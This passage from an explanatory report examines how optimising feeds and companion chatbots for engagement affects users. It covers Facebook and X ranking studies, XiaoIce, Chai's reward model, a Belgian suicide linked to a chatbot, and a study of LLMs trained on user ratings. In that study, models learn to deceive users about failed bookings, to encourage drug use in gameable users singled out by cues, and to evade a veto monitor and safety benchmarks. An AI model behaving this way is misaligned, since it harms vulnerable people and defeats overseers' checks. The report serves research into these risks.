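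These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs negative campaigns may be happy to blame an algorithm. But their accounts are similar across several countries, and they describe how the posts in a feed can become angrier without any model discovering how to make people angry, simply because publishers notice which posts do well and write more of them.

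Facebook later reversed parts of the change. One component of the score, *downstream MSI*, ranked a post higher if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. An executive who proposed extending the change wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension, but that the company wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook also lowered the weight on reactions in stages and set the weight on "angry" to zero in September 2020. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

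In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. A company spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

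### What ranking amplifies

The Facebook documents describe what happened after a change to one formula, while Milli and colleagues compared feeds with and without ranking for the same people. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

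The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how much the answers typically vary, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt angrier after the ranked tweets (0.27 SD) and slightly worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD), but they felt a little happier too.

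The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, since people might just like emotional tweets. Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the newest ones (by 0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that ranking makes people spend more time on the site. In politics, then, the ranking was getting engagement with tweets that people said they wanted to see less than the newest ones.

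Ranking by what people say they want has a drawback too. Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third timeline from the tweets each participant valued most. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from leaving out tweets by the other side. Participants saw about as much hostility towards their opponents as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side.

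The results from Facebook are more mixed. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting users newest-first feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). On Facebook, posts with uncivil content fell by 43% without ranking, which fits the Twitter findings, but political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69% (UT Austin, *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*). On Instagram, incivility did not fall.

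The figure for untrustworthy content may depend on unusual circumstances. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, some of them designed to make untrustworthy news less visible. The experiment therefore compared newest-first feeds with a ranked feed that limited untrustworthy news more than usual. Using other data from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period, which could explain a considerable part of the difference.

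There is good evidence that engagement ranking amplified angry political content on Twitter and some evidence that it amplified incivility on Facebook. How far this applies elsewhere depends on the weights each platform gives to different kinds of engagement, and platforms can change these weights at any time.

### Effects on feelings

In 2012, Facebook tested whether feeds affect emotions. The experiment became notorious when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published it as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. For one week, Facebook hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. The experiment had about 689,000 participants, and Facebook relied on its terms of use for their consent. People who saw fewer positive posts used a smaller share of positive words in their own posts, by about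 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, which the researchers could detect only because the experiment was so big. Word counts are also a poor measure of feelings. Someone whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may tone down their own good news without feeling any worse.

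*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment that questioned people directly. The study, which *Science* published in 2025, is the source of the two-degree shift mentioned above. The researchers recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others.

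Participants answered short questions inside the feed about how they felt. On a 100-point scale, those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad than the control group. Those who saw more hostile posts were angrier and sadder by about the same amounts. But a survey after the experiment, which covered participants' emotions over the whole week, found no significant difference. The feed changed how people felt while they were reading it, but the effect probably didn't last.

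Longer experiments have also found no effect on general wellbeing. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, detected none after seven weeks with or without X's ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried five alternative rankings for up to six months and also found none.

### Effects on opinions

Most of the research on opinions concerns *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Guess and colleagues found that newest-first feeds had no significant effect on it, even though the feeds changed what people saw and cut their time on the platforms (by about a fifth, judging by the figures from UT Austin). Two parallel experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other showing fewer posts from like-minded sources,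 also found no significant effect.

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) calculates that these experiments were large enough to rule out effects of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. He says they don't settle how much social media has polarised the United States, because the surveys took place after about six weeks on average, the changes affected only each participant's own feed and not their friends' feeds, and Facebook had already cut back on partisan content. His rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. He still doubts that social media is the main cause, partly because American polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries don't show a similar increase.

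In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, showing participants fewer hostile posts made them feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and showing them more made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. This is a more direct test of the effect of hostile posts than switching people to a newest-first feed, which removes some hostile posts and may add others.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five rankings, which, for example, promoted compassionate posts, inserted news from a range of reliable sources, or chose posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value. On average across the five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, and it could be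 a fluke because it was only just statistically significant and was one of ten main outcomes. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

The result also doesn't contradict the 2020 experiments, which could easily have missed an effect of 0.027 SD. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would adapt their posts to the new ranking and because the change would also reach mobile apps, which their extension couldn't. That is plausible given how publishers responded to MSI, but nobody has tested it.

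In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the newest-first feed for seven weeks, and found an effect on opinions that the earlier comparisons could have missed. Among people who had previously used the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, these users were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the newest-first one had no such effect, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

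The asymmetry likely arose because people began to follow conservative activists whom the ranked feed had shown them, and those activists' posts would keep appearing even in a newest-first feed. If so, experiments that only switch ranking off, like the one on Facebook, start after much of the effect has already happened. The two groups also differed before the experiment, because only 24% of participants had chosen the newest-first feed. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who chose different settings may also respond differently for reasons nobody measured.

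### Has a feed learned to change its users?

The study by Gauthier and colleagues found the effects closest to user tampering. Switching to X's ranked feed increased people's engagement by 0.14 SD and changed whom they followed. However, the feed may have selected posts only because they were popular. Its posts averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the newest-first feed, so a myopic ranker could also have chosen them.

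Experiments that compare a ranked feed with an unranked one can't show whether the system has learned to manipulate emotions, because they measure the total effect of ranking.

The engagement figures give some reason to doubt that today's feeds have learned a powerful hidden strategy for keeping people engaged. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's ranker had learned how to reshape people so that they stayed longer, outside researchers should have struggled to increase active time by reordering and replacing posts in a browser. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and they found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile posts. However, The Decoder, a technology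 news site, reports that in the published version of the study, people who saw less hostility spent slightly less time on X.

The incentive to change users is stronger in the RL systems for notifications and short-video retention, because their rewards explicitly include users' later behaviour. The browser-extension experiments couldn't test those systems because they work mainly on phones. Kuaishou and Meta could run the long comparison of RL and myopic systems on their own users.

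## Companion chatbots built for longer conversations: XiaoIce and Chai

A companion chatbot supplies one side of a conversation, whereas a social media feed chooses among posts that other people have written. The chatbot's developers can therefore optimise its words. Microsoft did this by trial and error with XiaoIce, a chatbot it launched in China in 2014. Chai Research, a Californian start-up, later automated part of the process with a model that predicts how users will react to each reply.

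### XiaoIce and conversation turns per session

XiaoIce had the persona of an 18-year-old girl who was sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and by July 2018 it had attracted 660 million users. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that XiaoIce's team aimed to maximise *conversation-turns per session* (CPS), the average number of turns in one sitting.

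The XiaoIce team averaged conversation-turns per session (CPS) over one to six months, because a shorter test would favour tricks that only prolong the current conversation. A reply like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can do this, but few people return to a chatbot that always talks like that. Practical skills such as controlling the lights shorten conversations at first, but the team expected them to build trust and so lead to more conversation later. Measuring over months therefore penalises tricks that drive people away, but not those that make people more attached.

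Zhou and colleagues describe conversation as a Markov decision process with two levels. At each turn, a top-level policy picks a skill, such as general chat, music or comforting, based on the conversation so far and estimates of the user's mood and interests. That skill's lower-level policy then picks the reply.

In practice, nobody trained XiaoIce this way from end to end. Keywords and classifiers triggered its skills, engineers wrote many of the lower-level policies by hand, and the team used A/B tests to decide what to keep. Zhou and colleagues mention joint optimisation with RL only as possible future work.

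One component suggested a new topic when users seemed to be losing interest because their messages had become bland ("OK", "I see", "go on"). In a month-long A/B test, this added 0.5 turns to the CPS of ordinary chat. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a user complains of boredom and then says they are going to bed. XiaoIce tells them to go ahead, but adds that it will be dreaming of its favourite singer. The user asks about him, XiaoIce offers to play one of his songs, and the conversation continues. This resembles the invented goodbye at the start of this report, except that XiaoIce uses charm instead of guilt.

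### How the empathy component worked

XiaoIce's empathy component first rewrote the user's message so that it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of a singer mentioned earlier. Classifiers then produced a list of labels called the *query empathy vector*. It recorded the topic, the user's intention, opinion and mood, how the mood had changed, and details such as age and personality from the user's profile. Finally, simple rules produced a *response empathy vector*, which specified the attitude the reply should express and the personality it should fit.

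The system then collected candidate replies, and a ranking model scored them partly by how well they matched this second vector. About 70% of the replies XiaoIce sent came from its own past conversations. People labelled example replies from 0 to 2 to train the ranking model. A 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation, and a 2 meant it was empathetic and would probably drive the conversation forward. When a user mentioned a stomach ache, a reply asking whether they had been drinking hot water was labelled 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" was labelled 2.

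These labels put empathy and conversation length on a single scale, so the ranking model could not learn to distinguish a kind reply from one that merely keeps people talking. For comments on users' photos, the team took the higher labels from its logs, based on how often users had followed up on each comment. Chai later did the same for whole conversations.

XiaoIce's average conversation-turns per session (CPS) rose from 5 in 2014 to 23 in 2016 and stayed there until 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's study. The empathy component produced no significant change in CPS in its A/B test on Weibo, a Chinese social network, but the number of active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. If the component caused that growth, it brought people back without making their conversations longer, and measuring only CPS would have missed its effect.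 But the user figures compare the same service at two dates, not two randomly chosen groups, and XiaoIce may have been growing for other reasons.

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that users described a more positive outlook and a feeling of emotional support. Zhou and colleagues worried that users might become addicted to a personality too perfect to find in a human being, or cut themselves off from other people. The longest text conversation they found lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. They introduced a 30-minute limit on each session to make people take breaks, in effect deciding that CPS could be too high.

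### Laboratory agents that tell jokes

Some researchers have used RL itself to train much smaller agents to hold people's attention. *Adapting conversational strategies in information-giving human-agent interaction* (Galland, Pelachaud and Pecune, 2022) describes an animated museum guide that chooses among seven moves, such as giving information, asking a question, offering to change the subject, telling a joke or sharing a personal opinion, which is a mild form of self-disclosure. The reward combines the information delivered with the visitor's engagement. Engagement here means attentiveness, estimated from signs such as smiles and open arms.

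The guide practised on simulated visitors, some of whom liked jokes and opinions while others only wanted to hear about the paintings. Visitors' engagement averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 when the guide picked its moves by fixed probabilities. The trained guide did worse than the simple one with visitors who cared only about the social side, because its reward also depended on delivering information. People who watched videos of the two guides saw no significant difference in the quality of the interaction.

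The designers also set a penalty for using the same social move twice in a row. At 1,000 points, it was five times the largest reward for completing the task. Without it, the guide might have learned to tell one joke after another. Galland and colleagues describe several similar earlier agents, including a robot that learned whether jokes, grimaces or sounds amused people most, and a dialogue system whose reward included the length of the conversation. All of them had only a few possible moves, so they are weak evidence of what an RL-trained companion could learn.

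### Chai's reward model

People use Chai's app to talk to characters such as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. The company had millions of users and a language model that could write almost anything. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these characters more engaging without paying anyone to label replies.

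They started with GPT-J, an open-source language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then labelled the replies in their logs according to what the user did next:

- *Continues*: the label is 1 if the user sent at least $K$ more messages, and 0 otherwise. They tried several values, and $K = 2$ worked best.
- *No retry*: the label is 0 if the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply, and 1 otherwise.
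- *Both*: the label is 1 only if the user kept writing and did not ask for a different reply.

Next, they trained a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that predicts the label from the reply and the conversation before it:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, \text{conversation so far})$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply and $y_i$ is its label. When a user sends a message, the chatbot writes $N$ candidate replies, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This is *best-of-N selection*, and Chai normally used $N = 4$.

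Chai Research called its pipeline reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the method in the paper is not RL because the reward model never changes the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues present the selection as a first step towards RL.

The reward model covers only the next message or two, so it is nearly myopic. However, Chai compared reward models by their effect on conversation length over about twelve hours, then tested those that beat the previous best for their effect on retention over 30 days. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop also selected nearly myopic systems by their results over a longer period.

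### Longer conversations and returning users

In the twelve-hour tests, conversations were 51% longer on average with a reward model trained on 12 million "continues" labels than with no reward model. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. Increasing $N$ from 4 to 16 made conversations a further 13.6% longer, but Chai kept to 4 because writing more candidates costs more and makes users wait. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

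Irvine and colleagues report a gain of up to 70%, but the largest gain in their tables is 51%. The 70% may come from combining that gain with the extra gain from 16 candidates, which would give 1.51 × 1.136 ≈ 1.71, or 71%.

The average also leaves out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would have made it unstable. On one day in October 2022, more than 6,000 of about 531,000 conversations (1.2%) were longer than 500 messages. The people most likely to be dependent on a chatbot are probably among those having these very long conversations, so the main measure provides the least information about the users at greatest risk.

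For the 30-day test, Chai assigned new users to one of three reward models or to none. The table shows the changes relative to having no reward model:

| Label that the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

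These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have remained after 30 days, the combined label would have kept about 13%.

The "continues" label lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. If Chai had picked a reward model by conversation length alone, it would have passed over the combined label, which improved retention two and a half times as much as "continues" did. The retention figures have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, so the combined label's lead over "no retry" could be due to chance. The gap between "continues" and "no retry" is more convincing, but it comes from a single experiment.

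One possible explanation is that people often answer a message because it confuses or provokes them. A reward model that scores such messages highly would prolong the current conversation without giving users a reason to come back. A user who doesn't ask for a different reply has at least accepted the one they got. This is a guess, because Irvine and colleagues don't analyse what kinds of reply each model scored highly.

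Retention is closer to what Chai wanted, but like conversation length, it doesn't show how users felt. Irvine and colleagues report no measure of users' wellbeing.

### How selection makes a rare habit common

Selection can change how a chatbot behaves even though its weights stay the same. Suppose that 5% of the candidate replies contain an emotional hook, such as a remark that the character would be lonely without the user, and that the reward model always prefers a reply with a hook. The user then sees a hook unless all $N$ candidates lack one. If the candidates are independent, the probability of seeing a hook is

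$$1 - 0.95^N$$

This is about 19% for $N = 4$ and 56% for $N = 16$. Chai later raised its number of candidates, and its founder, William Beauchamp, said in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, that it generates 16 for every reply. He put a typical session at 90 minutes and about 150 messages. In a session of that length, a user would see 7 or 8 hooks without selection, 28 with 4 candidates and 84 with 16.

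Selection can also get rid of a habit. If the reward model always scored replies with hooks below those without, a user would see a hook only when all the candidates had one, which for $N = 4$ happens about six times in a million. But selection can make a habit at most $N$ times as common, so it can't introduce one that the model never shows. RL has no such limit, and in the goodbye example it pushed the guilt-inducing reply towards 100%.

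The limit also disappears if a company trains the chatbot on the replies it has sent. Irvine and colleagues planned to do something like this by alternately updating the chatbot and the reward model on recent conversations. Suppose each update makes hooks as common among the candidates as they were among the replies users saw. After one round with $N = 4$, 19% of candidates have a hook. Selecting from four of these candidates raises the share to 56%, the same as a single round with 16 candidates, because $(0.95^4)^4 = 0.95^{16}$. A third round raises it to 96%.

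The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has published evidence that Chai's reward models gave higher scores to emotional hooks. They may have encouraged a milder habit. The description of *Blurring Reality*, an MLST podcast episode that Chai sponsored, mentions an AI that was trained to maximise engagement and began ending every message with a question. A reward model that predicts whether the user will write back would be expected to score such messages highly, because questions invite answers. But a podcast description is weak evidence, and ending a message with a question can also just be polite.

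### A death in Belgium

In March 2023, the month Irvine and colleagues published their results, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza on Chai's app. The article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), calls him Pierre. He was a health researcher with two young children, and had become increasingly anxious about climate change over the previous two years. He had also withdrawn from his family. About a year before he died, his wife urged him to go to an emergency department, where a psychiatrist saw no need to admit or treat him.

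La Libre's journalists read the conversations, which his widow had given them. They found that the chatbot hardly ever contradicted him and seemed to reinforce his worries. It also expressed something like jealousy, telling him, "I feel that you love me more than her." The Markup (2023) reports that when he spoke of suicide, the chatbot encouraged him.

His widow believes he would still be alive if he hadn't talked to the chatbot, and a psychiatrist who had treated him agrees. Their view deserves weight because they knew him, but nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. He was already in distress before he found the app. The chatbot may have made his crisis worse, or he may have turned to it because the crisis was already getting worse, or both.

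It is unclear whether engagement optimisation produced those replies. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai, told Vice in *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because all the optimisation towards being "more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. But Chai had also trained the model on novels, which could have led it to write such lines without a reward model. Nobody has published a comparison of its replies with and without the selection step.

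Chai responded by showing a message about getting help beneath conversations on suicide. Vice's reporters then tested the app and found that it would still produce dangerous content when asked. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, called the death "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

### From selection to reinforcement learning

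Chai has continued to optimise for engagement and retention. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) calls engagement the main objective and retention the industry standard, and describes both as proxies for the quality of a chat AI. In blending, several models take turns within one conversation. Beauchamp gives the example of sending half of a user's messages to a clever model and half to a funny one.

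Beauchamp also told Latent Space that waiting 30 days for retention results had been too slow, and that Chai had cut the wait to about three hours. The company now shows each new model to around 5,000 users, who rate it. These ratings measure what users like rather than what they do, and quick measures like this are easier to game. Beauchamp said he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, and wondered whether such gains were superficial.

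He believes that the app does people good. The first character to become popular was a therapist his sister had made, and he said that users with depression or eating disorders tell the company that their chatbots help them. These accounts may well be sincere, but people who feel worse and leave are less likely to write to the company.

By 2026, Chai was using RL to update its models' weights. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* reports that the models kept improving as the company increased the computing power for RL tenfold. It identifies the RL algorithms and the 1.6-trillion-parameter base model, but not the reward. If the reward still resembles the 2023 labels, the limit on what selection can amplify no longer applies. The financial incentive has grown too. Chai Research's 2026 press release, *Conversation with CHAI AI*, reports annualized revenue of $100 million. In it, Beauchamp also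 said he thought the latest version of the app was its safest yet.

Engagement can rise for reasons other than manipulation. While engagement with Meta's AI characters was rising, Nie and colleagues also raised the share of instructions the characters followed from 59% to 85%. Users may have stayed longer partly because the characters had become better at playing the roles people gave them.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a related experiment in which a reward model predicted whether users would give a message a "love" reaction, and RL trained a chatbot to earn more of them. In a live A/B test, a version that gave this prediction moderate weight earned 9.7% more love reactions than the baseline. A version that gave it more weight earned 28% more, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to an affectionate goodbye.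 A reward for conversation length would have discouraged these endings.

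## An experiment that trained chatbots on simulated user approval

Chai's results show that optimising for users' reactions can bring people back, but not whether it can teach a chatbot to harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a well-behaved language model to earn good ratings and compared its behaviour before and after. The trained model encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them and still gave everyone else sensible advice. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

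The reward in this experiment is user feedback (ratings of replies) rather than engagement. Companies want this feedback for much the same reasons they want engagement. Williams and colleagues call feedback *gameable* if a chatbot can make it positive by harmful means. Ordinary users can give gameable feedback because they like to hear that they are right, they rate a reply before its consequences appear, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. A few may also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

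### The training loop

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The same model also played most of the users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini taking over in one setting. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so that no training run used the same one twice. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model talks to a large number of simulated users.
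2. The simulated users rate each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and training ignores the other 140.
4. Training makes the replies in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

The next round starts with the updated model, and training continues until the ratings stop rising.

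Step 4 uses *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), named after two psychologists whose theory of how people weigh gains and losses inspired its formula. KTO needs only single replies labelled good or bad, whereas many methods of training on preferences need a judgement about which of two replies to the same message is better. Users rarely provide such comparisons. KTO raises the probability of each good reply relative to a reference copy of the model, and lowers the probability of each bad one.

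Unlike Chai's selection step, KTO changes the model's weights. If a slightly more flattering reply does well in one round, the next round starts with a model more likely to give replies like it.

### What the model learned in four settings

In *therapy talk*, simulated users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or a violent temper to a therapy chatbot. In the first version, all of them wanted approval, and the model learned to give it. One user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to hide the missing stock.

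In *booking assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. The user can't see this and gives low ratings to replies that mention an error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking.

In the *action advice* setting, users are unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or gambling. If they go ahead, the simulation gives them a good experience, and they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. This setting is the closest to user tampering, because the model gets higher ratings by changing what the user does next.

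In *political questions*, users reveal their views through how they phrase their questions. The model already tended to agree with these views before training, and afterwards it strongly agreed with even the most extreme ones.

The starting model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on risky actions, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO has no special way of searching for new tactics and depends on the model happening to produce a reply that scores better. Small variations in harmless replies were apparently enough to show which changes raised the score.

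### Why 2% of users was enough

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of simulated user. Gameable users gave high ratings to replies that supported the harmful behaviour, while the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, like the notes a chatbot with memory keeps. The profiles implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

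When 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and well with the rest. It was almost as harmful towards the gameable users as when they made up a much larger share.

A small calculation shows why maximising the reward leads to this. Suppose that a gameable user rates encouragement 8 and honest advice 4, while any other user rates them 3 and 7. (These ratings are invented.) Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see about them. Encouragement earns $8q + 3(1-q) = 3 + 5q$ on average, and honest advice earns $4q + 7(1-q) = 7 - 3q$. Encouragement pays better when

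$$3 + 5q > 7 - 3q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the model can't tell users apart, $q$ is 0.02 for everyone, and the best policy is to give them all honest advice, for an average rating of 6.94. If it can recognise every gameable user, it can encourage them and advise the rest, for an average of 7.02. The gain is only 0.08, but it involves no loss of reward elsewhere, because the other 98% of users get the same replies as before.

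The cue doesn't have to be perfect. If a certain remark appears in the profiles of 90% of gameable users and 1% of others, then $q$ among users with that remark is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098) ≈ 0.65, so encouraging all of them still earns more approval on average. About a third of the people who received the harmful encouragement would have wanted honest advice.

A rare type of user provides fewer examples to learn from, but in a forum post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data, and 2% of a large company's users is still many people.

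Williams and colleagues tested whether the model could identify gameable users only because their profiles contained the word "gullible". They used populations in which half the users were gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more careful at first.

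Another version gave both groups identical openings, so the model could tell them apart only by what they said later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. The model can therefore identify gameable users without a label, but it makes more mistakes, some of which harm people who never rewarded the behaviour.

Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. A model can also learn to exploit their mistakes, but it usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general.

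### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues expected they could prevent much of this by adding examples of harmless behaviour from two public collections to the training data. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the model still learned the harmful behaviour even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones, so that the model would not train on them as good examples. They tried basing the veto on a general question about harm, a long list of principles, or a strict five-point scale, and also tried a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

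In the booking setting, vetoes made the problem harder to detect. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and more often steered users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users would eventually discover a false confirmation, but they might never find out that the model raised doubts about the weather because the booking tool was broken.

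The vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. GPT-4o-mini often missed the subtle steering in the booking and advice settings. This happened in the booking setting even though it had been told that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was an example of deception.

GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations in therapy talk and politics, and those it missed were mild. The trained model still became harmful. According to the forum post, it learned from the remaining conversations that slightly more harmful replies earned slightly better ratings, and went further in the same direction. By the end, GPT-4o-mini was vetoing almost all the therapy conversations. The strict scale's cut-off was about the level of harm that the untrained model already showed in therapy talk, so even data no more harmful than the starting point could teach the model to become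 more harmful.

The most useful finding for anyone who plans to train on user ratings is that removing every harmful example isn't enough if the ratings consistently favour the more harmful of two acceptable replies. The results also suggest that using the same judge on the finished chatbot's replies could block most of the harm in therapy talk and politics, but not in the other two settings.

### Why standard tests missed the problem

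A company would normally test a model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests measure, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and whether it praises a poem more when the user says they like it. In the toxicity test, the model finishes sentences, and the most offensive results are scored.

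Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model, and the one trained to advise people on risky actions became less sycophantic on these tests. None of the test questions included a profile of a dependent user asking for permission to gamble, so they lacked the cues that prompted the model's behavior with such users.

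The extra safety data made the tests more misleading. It improved the therapy model's scores without making the model less harmful to users, so a company relying on the tests would have thought the data had fixed the problem.

A reader of the forum post asked whether the tests would reveal the problem if they included the context of a gameable user. The researchers guessed that they would, and said that a company could afford to test its chatbot periodically with the memories it holds about each user. But the tester needs those memories or must know which cues to try. Outside auditors usually have neither, and they would be unlikely to guess a cue as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

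### What the model wrote about its reasons

The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to reason in a hidden "scratchpad" before replying, which it had never done in training. They wanted to know whether this would stop the harmful replies, and it almost never did.

In most cases the model justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote in the user's profile that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. The model usually recommended the drug anyway, reasoning that the doctors were wrong, and advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. When the researchers changed only a user's character traits, from dependent to independent, the model instead reasoned about the dangers of drugs and how to avoid them.

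Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, after people's habit of finding reasons to do what they already want to do. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, later found it in all five settings they tried. It grew during training when the rewarded behaviour conflicted with the model's later instructions.

A few scratchpads openly mentioned exploiting the user's weaknesses, but this is weak evidence of intent because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The prompt also told the model to keep asking itself why it had each goal until it reached the "root" of its motivation. A language model told to name a deeper motive will name one, and if it has just given a harmful reply, it may well write what a villain would say. The model's advice changed when only the user's traits changed, which is much better evidence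 of targeting than anything in the scratchpads.

### How much simulated users can show

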